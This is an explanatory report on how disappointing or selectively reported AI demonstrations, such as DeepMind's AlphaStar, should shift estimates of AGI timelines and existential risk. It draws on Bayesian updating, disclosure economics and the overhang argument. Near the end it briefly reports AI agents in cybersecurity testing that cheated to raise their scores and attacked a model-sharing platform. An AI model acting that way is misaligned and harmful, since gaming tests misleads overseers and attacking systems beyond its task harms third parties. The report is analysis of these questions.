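# Whether AI capability demonstrations that look like progress toward AGI should raise or lower estimates of existential risk

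## The question and the StarCraft case that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though authors draw the line in different places. Many researchers worry that AGI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, existential risk means the probability of such an outcome. Estimates of it often depend on timelines, which are probability distributions over the date when AGI (or another stated level of AI) arrives. Timelines depend in turn on capability demonstrations, which are publicised results that someone presents as showing what an AI system can do, such as a match won, a benchmark score, a proof or a product release.

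When an AI demonstration turns out to be weaker than it looked, it is not obvious whether an observer should raise or lower their estimate of existential risk. The technology is less advanced than the observer thought, which sounds like good news, but the reports about it were also less informative, which sounds like bad news. Zack M. Davis raised this problem in November 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, during an argument over AlphaStar, a system built by the AI laboratory DeepMind to play the video game StarCraft II.

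### The matches of December 2018

StarCraft II is a war game that people usually play one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources, puts up buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the other side's base. Both players act in real time, and neither can see the whole map, so good players send units to scout what the opponent is building and change their plans accordingly. The game is hard for a computer. At any moment AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions, and it had to take thousands of actions before it learned whether it had won.

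DeepMind trained the system in two stages, first teaching a neural network to imitate recorded human games. Copies of that network then played one another in what the company called a league. They improved through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more reward, in this case by winning.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against two professional players. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates the first match to 12 December 2018, when AlphaStar won all five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch. Wünsch specialised in Zerg but played as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when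 it released them in a live broadcast and a written announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). Komincz played one more game during the broadcast, against a newer version, and won.

Many spectators thought AlphaStar had won simply by clicking faster than its opponents. In its announcement, DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, noting that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Five days later, the company clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated Wünsch's count and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

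Korzekwa, who worked at AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, went through the recordings to see what the bursts consisted of. In the second game between Komincz and AlphaStar, Komincz had the higher five-second peak, at a rate of 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which probably did not improve his position. AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, while giving its troops precisely timed commands.

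For comparison, Korzekwa examined fifteen more recordings, of professionals playing each other. The professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he could not say with confidence that any of them had passed 450. In every game AlphaStar won against Komincz, it had a burst of nearly 500. These figures are rough, because Korzekwa separated combat from other play by eye and did not claim to be an expert on the game. Still, the gap is wide, and his conclusion that AlphaStar probably won through speed looks better supported than DeepMind's.

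The December versions also saw the whole visible map at once, while human players see one screenful at a time and have to move a camera. An article in The Conversation described the contest with Komincz as "hardly a level playing field", though it still counted AlphaStar as an impressive advance. The version that lost in January had to move a camera, but it had also trained for only seven days, and Komincz had found an obvious failure in how it managed its units. The defeat therefore does not show how much the wider view had mattered.

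### Grandmaster level, and a sceptic

DeepMind's next test addressed most of these complaints. In the summer of 2019, new versions of AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official server. They played all three races, moved a camera, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player approved the limits. DeepMind's second statement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported on 30 October that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with every race and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Grandmaster is the game's top league, with room for 200 players in each region.

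*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the fuller account. The final version of AlphaStar was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, after 30 games with each race in addition to those an earlier version had played. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar met a stream of opponents who did not know what they were facing, so these results did not directly measure how far an opponent could exploit it over repeated games. In a smaller experiment, they raised the limit on how fast AlphaStar could act and were surprised to find that it played worse. They guessed that it had spent its training refining how it fought battles instead of learning varied strategies.

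A few days later the LessWrong user orthonormal, who had watched a lot of professional StarCraft, published *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019). Orthonormal gave DeepMind full credit for progress in reinforcement learning (RL), because getting trial-and-error learning to work at all among so many possible actions had taken breakthroughs beyond those that Go had required. But orthonormal argued that AlphaStar lacked strategy. It had a few solid plans for each race and carried them out superbly, more or less regardless of what the opponent did.

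The evidence came from recordings of the summer's games, and the most vivid example involved buildings. The position of any one building hardly matters, but the layout of a whole base determines whether troops can get out and attackers can get in. In one game, AlphaStar was playing Terran and had boxed in its new units with its own factories. Terran buildings can lift off the ground, so a human would have flown one out of the way. AlphaStar destroyed a factory, then started rebuilding it before the units had left. Korzekwa had noticed similar blunders in September, and had also noticed that AlphaStar didn't change tactics that weren't working.

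The other weaknesses concerned scouting and the late game. AlphaStar was poor at adapting its play to what it discovered. Zerg depends on such adaptation more than the other races do, and AlphaStar's Zerg versions had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The versions of AlphaStar learned by playing each other, so this also hurt its Protoss and Terran versions, which had never practised against a Zerg player who held off attacking. Zerg was AlphaStar's lowest-rated race, which fits this account.

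The post attributed all of this to AlphaStar's lack of causal reasoning. A human player can foresee how an opponent might respond to a move and choose a different one. AlphaStar's league arrived at similar behaviour through selection. When one version found a new attack, the versions that lost to it were replaced by versions that did not, leaving a habit of play with no representation of the reason for it. Such a process can copy the behaviour of a player who reasons about causes, but it has to meet each threat in training first, and orthonormal thought that covering the game as widely as humans do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford. The post described genuine causal reasoning as "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI."

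Some of the evidence was weaker than it first seemed. Readers traced the factory game to a version of AlphaStar from the middle of its training, not the final one. A commenter who had said that AlphaStar never scouted for buildings withdrew the claim after watching project members discuss examples of it doing so, though the project members agreed that it scouted less well than it did other things. Vinyals and colleagues had also tested AlphaStar against programs that followed particular human strategies and had taken no part in its training. Its results against them improved as training went on, which is some evidence that it could handle more than what it had already met.

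The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the diagnosis. He thought causal reasoning was a kind of computation that a search through possible neural networks could eventually find. DeepMind's Go program played extremely well even without looking ahead through possible moves, and it was not clear to him in what sense it failed to reason about causes. On this view, AlphaStar may have blundered only because its network was small, not because it lacked some key idea. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and Christiano's best guess was that competing with a human would take between a trillion and a quadrillion. The two diagnoses imply different timelines, because a company can buy the computers for a larger network but can't plan when someone will have a new idea.

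AlphaStar had almost never won a game against the very best players, and David Silver, one of the project's leaders, had said that DeepMind "may rest at this point". This led orthonormal to infer that the laboratory had realized it needed another breakthrough and had decided to "throw in the towel while making it look like they were claiming victory."

That inference was wrong. DeepMind returned with a more polished AlphaStar, which won four out of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. In a comment under the post, orthonormal withdrew the claim that DeepMind had given up but kept the rest of the argument. Two of the four wins had been very narrow. AlphaStar still left holes between its buildings, and in the game it lost, it kept producing units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger ones. Another reader doubted that beating a world champion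 meant much, since skill against humans is not the same as skill against this program. Serral had also played without a warm-up or his own equipment. A streamer who faced AlphaStar at the same event, under the same handicaps, won seven games out of ten and seemed to have worked out how to beat it by the end.

### Davis's question

Davis replied to the sentence about the towel by asking what it would mean for existential risk if DeepMind had stopped making progress and presented this as a triumph. It might be "mildly good news", because the field was less advanced than it looked. Or it might be "extremely bad news", because marketing pressures distort even the reports of people whose job is to understand AI, so nobody can find out what is going on. Davis called the second situation "information warfare".

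Another commenter asked what was misleading about DeepMind's reports. The company had said clearly, near the top of its statement, that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. The word "Grandmaster" was also fair, since chess grandmasters are about as rare among ranked chess players, though a reader who knew nothing about StarCraft might make too much of the word.

Davis conceded that the claims about rank were accurate, and that if orthonormal was wrong about DeepMind's motives, the original question had lost its premise. But Davis held that researchers should also intend to inform, and that they can fail to do so without writing a false sentence, by publishing true results because they impress and leaving out those that do not. Davis had worked through the logic of this selective reporting some weeks earlier in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). For AlphaStar, Davis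 posed a thought experiment: if DeepMind's researchers would agree in private that their system does not really do strategy, why did they not say so just as bluntly in the announcement? The natural answer is that nobody disparages their own work. Davis saw this as the problem, because it means that the people who know most about AI systems have incentives to impress, limited only by the requirement that they not say anything false.

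The October reports on AlphaStar are a poor example of this. The paper stated that the test did not cover repeated play, and DeepMind's statement quoted Komincz as saying that he could still spot weaknesses. Neither put the matter in orthonormal's terms, but the researchers may not have believed that AlphaStar lacked strategy, and Davis said explicitly that the private confession was hypothetical.

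The January announcement is a much better example, though the exchange hardly touched on it. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional. DeepMind published this relevant figure in good time, but it led readers towards a conclusion that the recordings do not support, because the average hid the bursts of activity that mattered. This could happen without anyone lying. Outsiders noticed the problem and the company added its clarification in less than a week, which suggests that the distortion was real but easy to spot. One commenter found this somewhat reassuring, because the people who worry about AI risk had seen through the comparison quickly and were probably never its intended audience.

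One commenter's reply runs against both of Davis's options. It accepted orthonormal's account of what AlphaStar lacked and took it as evidence that AGI was close. If genuine causal reasoning was the only thing missing, the field was one step, perhaps one idea, away. The commenter put the chance of AGI at only 10% over the next ten years, but the inference is still reasonable. Somebody who thought five ideas were missing and learns that only one is should shorten their timelines, even if the current system cannot get its own troops out of its base. A different commenter observed that 90% of the time needed to reach AGI might have passed while AI systems were still virtually useless compared with a human.

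### Two readings

Davis's question contains two lines of thought. On the slower-progress reading, if a demonstration is weaker than it looked, AGI is further off and the risk is lower. On the distorted-information reading, if reports of AI progress are misleading, society will handle AI worse and the risk is higher.

The two readings answer different questions, although the "or" in Davis's wording makes them look like rival answers to one. The slower-progress reading is about how much AI systems can do and how long it will be before they can do much more. The distorted-information reading is about whether the people who must make decisions about AI know what they need to know. Both could be correct about the same event, and the overall estimate would then move in the direction of the larger effect. Logic alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so Davis's "mildly" and "extremely" are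 already a guess about the sizes.

Each reading also needs premises that the AlphaStar episode does not establish. The slower-progress reading assumes that a weak result means AGI is further away, which the "one idea away" commenter denied. It also assumes that AGI would be safer if it arrived later, but that depends on what people would do with the extra years, and StarCraft matches provide no evidence about this.

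The distorted-information reading holds only if the distortion is news. One commenter, who had read earlier reports of inflated results, said that this one was not very surprising. Someone in that position already has a low opinion of AI announcements, and so has little reason to revise anything. The distortion must also reach people whose decisions matter and make those decisions worse. Davis thought it would, arguing that a civilisation acting on inaccurate models chooses badly, much as a single agent does.

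People arguing about this in 2019 mostly overlooked a third possibility, that the demonstration is as strong as it looks. AlphaStar came closer to this when it beat Serral, and by late 2026 such cases are common. In such cases, both readings reverse. An observer who lowered an estimate of existential risk on hearing about the trapped units should, by the same reasoning, raise it when a system turns out to have no such weakness. The developer's report was also accurate and left out nothing important, which is a modest reason to trust the next one.

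## How far a selectively reported success should move an observer

A demonstration is evidence that AGI is near only if it was more likely to appear with AGI near than with AGI far away. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. The observer multiplies their prior odds (the odds they gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence) by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The product is the odds they should give the hypothesis afterwards.

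Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI is near, say within ten years. A developer then announces an impressive result. The observer trusts developers to report candidly, and thinks such a result had a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it is far. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the estimate rises to 43%.

Now suppose that developers can stage such a result almost regardless of how advanced their systems are. They might choose a task that suits the system, or make many attempts and publish the best one. The result then has a probability of 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is far, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.36 and the estimate rises only to 25%.

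Somebody who took the announcement at face value and later learns of the staging should therefore lower their estimate from 43% to 25%. This reverses most of the update, but the estimate stays slightly above the original 20% because staging sometimes fails, and it fails more often for a developer with little to show. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), by the blogger dkl9, makes the same point about people who choose a conclusion before arguing for it. Such people can't make a convincing case for every falsehood, so a convincing case is still some evidence.

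This limits the slower-progress reading. An observer who came to expect AGI sooner because of an announced result has reason to return to their earlier estimate on learning that the result was staged. The staging is not, by itself, a reason to expect AGI later than that earlier estimate, so an observer who ignored the announcement has no need to change theirs.

Observers rarely know whether a developer is being candid. If this observer thinks candour and staging equally likely, the announcement raises their estimate that AGI is near to 32%. It also raises from 50% to 64% their estimate that the developer stages results, because developers who do so have impressive results to announce more often. An announcement can therefore reduce trust in reports even when no one has exposed any staging.

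### How the speaker chose what to say

The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 describe how developers decide what to publish, which an observer can't infer from a true statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, illustrated the problem with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener then has to estimate how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

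Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker settled on those three flips before seeing any results, the probability is 89%. If the speaker mentions every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. This last speaker is much like the developer who can nearly always find something impressive to show.

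Yudkowsky also warned against using selection to dismiss unwelcome evidence. People who know a debate well have usually heard their own side's best arguments already, so an argument from the other side gives them no reason to suspect that there is more evidence for their own side that they haven't seen. Selection matters most to people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, as most people are on the day a laboratory announces a new system.

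### Evidence must be able to point both ways

If a demonstration would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky derived the exact relation, where H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the observer might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. In the candid version of the example, the observer should give the demonstration a 42% probability. If it appears, the estimate rises to 43%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 3%. The weighted average is 20%, the observer's starting estimate. When the observer already expects a demonstration, seeing it can't raise the estimate much, but not seeing it can lower the estimate a lot. In the staged version, the demonstration has a 75% probability, and it raises the estimate only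 to 25%, while its absence would lower it to 4%.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote a book attacking the way courts tried them. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Since no observation could have counted in her favour, they could have convicted her without looking at any of this evidence.

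Davis's question can lead to a similar mistake. An observer could raise their estimate of existential risk when a demonstration succeeds, because it suggests AGI is near, and raise it again when the demonstration turns out to be hollow, because that suggests reports are misleading. Both increases can be consistent if candid reports of weakness, such as a developer calling a modest result modest or saying that its system failed, would lower the observer's estimate enough to balance them. An observer who can't name any announcement that would have lowered their estimate should have started with a higher one.

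The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI releases in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), after noticing that many people became much more worried about existential risk whenever a better model came out. Carlsmith explains that people can often predict which direction they will update in, though the rule is commonly misunderstood as ruling this out. A person who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident. The small chance of a very large drop in confidence balances the likely small increase.

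Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their estimate today should then be 42%. Carlsmith worried that many such people would say 10% or 18%, because a distant system does not frighten them yet, and would jump to 50% once they saw it. An outcome they had been fairly confident of would then change their estimate far more than it should.

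The rule also limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. An estimate has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, because otherwise the average of the possible future estimates would be higher than the present one. Carlsmith found a related mistake in his own estimates. He had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of the relevant advanced AI systems by then at 65%, which together imply a risk of only about 8% if the systems arrive. He expected to think the risk was higher than that when he faced such machines, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

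This correction assumes that the later reaction is sounder. Carlsmith grants that a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk of a crash now merely because they know they will panic on board. He trusts his future self about AI mainly because he will have more data by then. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about oneself and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

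Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive and will probably be safe should expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Katja Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They will probably pass the point where they would have seen a sign if there were no waterfall, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, each successful AI demonstration may reasonably add a little to someone's worry, but it can't justify a rise from 8% to 50% unless they also learn something surprising about how dangerous AGI would be.

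He also recalls hearing someone worried about AI say in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This breaks the rule as plainly as the witch trials did. If a capable system is evidence of danger, then an incapable one, or a capable one that behaves well, must be at least weak evidence of safety.

### What developers would have shown if they had it

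Learning that a developer staged a result left the estimate above the prior. To push it below, the observer needs another premise, that developers would have shown something stronger if they had it. The staged example had only two outcomes, a demonstration or none. Splitting demonstrations into strong and modest ones, without changing the totals of 0.95 and 0.7, shows what difference this makes:

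| What the developer shows | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Estimate that AGI is near, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong result | 0.70 | 0.10 | 64% |
| Only a modest result | 0.25 | 0.60 | 9% |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4% |

An observer who knows only that the developer has shown something should stay at 25%. If the result turns out to be modest, they should drop to 9%. Although a modest result is a real achievement, a developer close to AGI would probably have had a better one and shown it.

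In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom studied when this kind of inference is sound. He modelled a seller who has several pieces of information about a product and wants a buyer to purchase as much as possible. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. Milgrom proved that if disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something, the seller reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

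For example, if a product's quality runs from 1 to 10, a seller with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that any seller who stays quiet has at most a 9, so sellers with a 9 will prove that too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, buyers correctly treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

Milgrom's proof uses the same identity as conservation of expected evidence. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But across all cases, the buyer's opinion must average out to its starting point, whether or not the seller discloses fully. The seller's reports therefore can't leave the buyer with too high an opinion in some cases, because they would then have to leave the buyer with too low an opinion in others. Sanford Grossman had developed essentially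 the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledged, and also published it in 1981.

In a second version of the model, which is closer to an AI launch, the buyer has time to take in only a few of the seller's many observations. Milgrom showed that this version has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing) in which the seller always presents the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst one shown. If a laboratory records five hundred attempts at a task and releases the best five, viewers should treat the weakest of those five as an upper limit on the quality of the other 495.

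In both versions the seller wants the buyer to think as highly of the product as possible, and the buyer knows what kind of information the seller has. AI developers often don't fit this description. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken showed that unravelling stops when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker is informed. A speaker with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. A laboratory that publishes no score on a difficult test may have done badly, or may never have run the test.

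Developers may also want to look less advanced than they are. A strong result can show rivals which approach works, or prompt governments to regulate. It might also be dangerous to publish. For example, one commenter in a 2019 LessWrong discussion said that if a researcher expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together neatly, saying so makes it more likely, since somebody else may then combine them.

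This kind of secrecy can make a modest result raise the estimate rather than lower it. In the example, if developers hide half of their strong results and show modest ones instead, a modest result lowers the estimate only from 20% to 19%. If they hide every strong result, a modest one raises the estimate to 25%, because it then has the same probabilities as a staged demonstration. A modest result starts to raise the estimate when they hide more than about 58% of their strong results. Outsiders can't observe this fraction, so they often can't know whether a modest result should lower their estimate.

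Observers can also read too much into what others leave unsaid. Another commenter in the same discussion told a story about the American Space Shuttle. The official justification was that it would save money, but the figures didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were acting rationally, wrongly inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy so they would be ready when they found out what it was.

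### The argument that timelines were a scam

The discussion was about *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), an essay by the former AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned less with particular demonstrations than with the forecasts people attach to them. She argued that social and financial pressures systematically push people to say that AGI is close, and that the public was "being duped into believing a lie."

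One of these pressures is money, since a project that promises big results soon can ask for more funding. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Another pressure is fear of falling behind. Taylor compared talk of rivals who might build AGI first to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, a supposed Soviet lead that the US Air Force used to argue for more missiles. A reader objected that Taylor's source described poor intelligence and political manipulation rather than a lie.

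The essay also claimed that the field punishes its critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote on Twitter that deep learning could not reason, some prominent researchers complained that he offered no alternative rather than disputing the point. Taylor argued that if critics may speak only when they have a rival plan for building AGI, the public will hear only from people with such plans. This part of the evidence held up badly. Zachary Lipton, whom Taylor had quoted, replied that the quotation lacked context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon, and Taylor added a correction. Yann LeCun, another of the researchers, was saying publicly at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far off.

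Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the most general reply. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but could imagine an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards almost anything else. If someone could assemble such a list of biases whether or not short timelines were mistaken, the list has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move an observer. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least measure pressures in both directions.

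Other commenters added pressures that Taylor had left out. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed because of inflated promises, and treated long timelines as the respectable view. One commenter pointed out that a researcher does best by saying that AGI is far away but ordinary applications will be profound, since this makes the work sound important without raising awkward questions about safety.

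Taylor answered that writing an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias would have required lying. Taylor added that courts don't refuse to hear a case because somebody could argue the other side, and that nobody can prove that no equally strong opposing case exists. This is a fair response to the claim that lists of biases are always worthless, but it doesn't establish which way the pressures ran overall. By 2019, enough eminent researchers were saying that AGI was distant to make that a real question.

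Even if Taylor was right about every pressure, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. Strong incentives to predict AGI soon make such predictions likely whether or not they are true, as with the staged demonstration. An observer should then give little weight to the survey Taylor cited, in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, and return to their earlier estimate. They should not move to longer timelines than that, and Taylor explicitly denied arguing that executives' mistakes made the opposite view correct. Estimating how far off AGI is still requires technical evidence. Taylor conceded that the essay would have been substantially different, or would not have existed, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed to have merit.

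People with an incentive to promote a technology can also be right about it. Six years later, a participant in the discussion admitted to having been "way too bearish" about the practical impact of AI, and wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that the public underrated it.

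## Whether slower progress means lower risk

Suppose an observer has good reason to expect AGI later than they did before, perhaps because a leading developer showed a modest result when it would have shown a strong one if it could. Whether they should also lower their estimate of existential risk depends on how dangerous AGI would be at each date when it might arrive. Total risk is a weighted sum:

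Total risk = sum over dates t of P(AGI arrives at t) × P(existential catastrophe | AGI arrives at t)

Suppose the risk is 20% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 10% if it arrives later. An observer who sees a 50% chance of early arrival should put the total risk at 15%. If a disappointing demonstration cuts that chance to 30%, the total falls to 13%. But if late arrival is instead slightly more dangerous than early arrival, with a risk of 22%, the same news raises the total from 21% to 21.4%.

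In both cases, the total changes by the probability that moved (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference between the early and late risks. Whether it rises or falls depends only on whether AGI would be safer if it came later. The change is small for such a large revision in timelines. Even when delay halves the danger, the total changes by only two percentage points, which fits Davis's word "mildly".

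### What extra years are worth

The basic case for delay is that making AI safe takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that developers have to make sure at each stage that the next systems they build won't destroy humanity, and that they will fail if they don't have enough time. AI systems may come to do most of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), but how much time they have will still matter.

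In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Christiano now wants developers to stop improving their most advanced algorithms until security and alignment are ready. His reasons, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises them in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), are that a very powerful system would probably leak or be stolen if its developer held it back, and that the developer might not notice in time that something was going wrong.

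Safety work is more valuable in the years close to AGI, however. In 2023, Christiano guessed that most of the AI safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe would be. Researchers learn more when they can study systems like the dangerous ones, and other people make more effort to adapt when the danger is immediate. If early work is a tenth as valuable, ten extra years of it are worth about as much as one extra year at the end. Someone who learns in 2019 that AGI is ten years further off should therefore be less reassured than the ten years would suggest, unless some of the extra time comes when capable systems already exist.

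### Overhang

Delay can also make the arrival of AGI more sudden, because unused computing power or ideas may build up and developers can then use them all at once. People who study AI risk call this buildup an overhang.

Altman's essay relied on this argument. He distinguished the date of the first AGI from the speed of takeoff, the transition from that AGI to much more powerful systems. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. He thought an early AGI would leave less computing power unused and make coordination between developers easier.

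*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the argument in more detail. The overhang may be lower now than it will be later, and a ban on large training runs would directly increase it. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so giving up some years now for a slower takeoff could make sense. But this works only if the benefit of a slower takeoff outweighs the harm of having fewer years overall, and both are hard to estimate.

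Readers of Altman's essay disagreed about whether the basic logic of the argument made sense. In a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one commenter pointed out that developers could still greatly increase the computing power they used, so AGI that arrived very soon would come with a large overhang. Another replied that if work on AGI were delayed ten years, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

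The first commenter then distinguished two ways AGI could take ten years. Developers might work on it continuously for the whole period, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. The second case leaves a much larger overhang.

Developers keep working after a disappointing demonstration, so it is usually evidence for the first case. The exception is when AGI requires a new idea. Computers keep improving while researchers look for the idea, so whoever finds it can run it on far more computing power than it needs. The two explanations of AlphaStar's blunders therefore imply different risks as well as different dates. If its network was too small, as Christiano suspected, developers would have to reach AGI by building larger and more expensive networks, which is a fairly gradual process. If it lacked causal reasoning, as orthonormal thought, AGI might come later but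 more suddenly.

Some readers also doubted Altman's motives. One noted that he later sought money to manufacture AI chips, which is odd for someone worried about an overhang, because more chips would add to the available computing power. This is a good reason to give little weight to Altman's endorsement of the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

In a rough 2023 estimate, Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of researchers all take time. Society would then lose a year early on and regain half a year later, and the two would balance if later years are twice as valuable.

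On this basis, Christiano thought that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and bad since. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world would have had longer to respond, and progress by 2023 would have been slower because researchers would already have used up the easy improvements. He admitted that he might change his mind, particularly if really good safety work turned out to need more capable models.

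The weakest step is the assumption that a jump now slows progress later. Preliminary work at AI Impacts, using a small dataset covering AI and other technologies, suggested that large advances did not affect the later rate of progress. If so, no later slowdown makes up for the half-year society lost to the jump.

Christiano's argument also favours speed only while the dangerous period is some way off. He noted at the time that faster progress could do serious harm if very risky AI was close. In November 2026 he said there was meaningful risk within six to twelve months, so by his own estimate the valuable years have begun. His call for a pause is consistent with what he wrote in 2023. People who still cite the overhang argument for going faster need to explain why they think those years are still ahead.

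People could keep using the AI systems they have if progress slowed. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed in an August 2026 interview that progress should slow immediately. He said a pause need not halt economic growth because there is a "product overhang", meaning that society has adopted so little of what current models can do.

The effect on risk also depends on which activity slows. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace distinguished slowing the start of training runs from slowing releases. If developers train systems as fast as before but release them later, the public sees fewer demonstrations and may think AGI is further away, even though development has not slowed. The gap between the best public and private systems also grows, which is another kind of overhang.

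### Different developers and lesser systems

The developers that lead today may not lead in ten years. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) observes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. The risk from a late AGI would then depend on how careful the new leaders are compared with today's. A weak demonstration by one company could therefore mean higher or lower risk, depending on who reaches AGI instead. Theft could also change who leads, which is why Christiano wants better security before anyone tries to slow down in the middle of rapid progress.

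The formula also counts risk only from the arrival of AGI, but AI systems could cause a catastrophe before then. A system might fail at some tasks that children find easy and still be extremely good at hacking or designing weapons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks cheated to improve their scores and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano told reporters that such incidents had so far done very little harm, but that more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible harm.

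Slower progress towards AGI can leave the world exposed to risks from narrower systems for longer. If the 20 points of probability in the earlier example moved to dates ten years later, the expected date of AGI would be two years later. If narrower systems carried a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in each year before AGI, and a successful AGI ended that danger, the extra two years of exposure would cancel the two-point benefit of the delay. One per cent a year is high, so the extra exposure probably reduces the benefit rather than eliminating it.

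Keeping control of AGI would not remove all the danger either. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that if someone develops AGI by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 12%. Half of this risk comes from loss of control over an AGI, and the rest from other disasters that AGI might cause or make worse.

### What kind of system is coming

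In the example so far, demonstrations have changed only the expected date of AGI. They also show what kind of system is coming, which can change the risk at every date. Suppose an impressive result raises the chance of AGI before 2035 from 50% to 70%. With the original risks of 20% if AGI arrives before 2035 and 10% if it arrives later, the total rises from 15% to 17%. But if the observer also concludes from the result that such systems are easy to control, and halves both risks, the total falls to 8.5%. Cutting both risks by about an eighth would cancel the effect of the shorter timelines.

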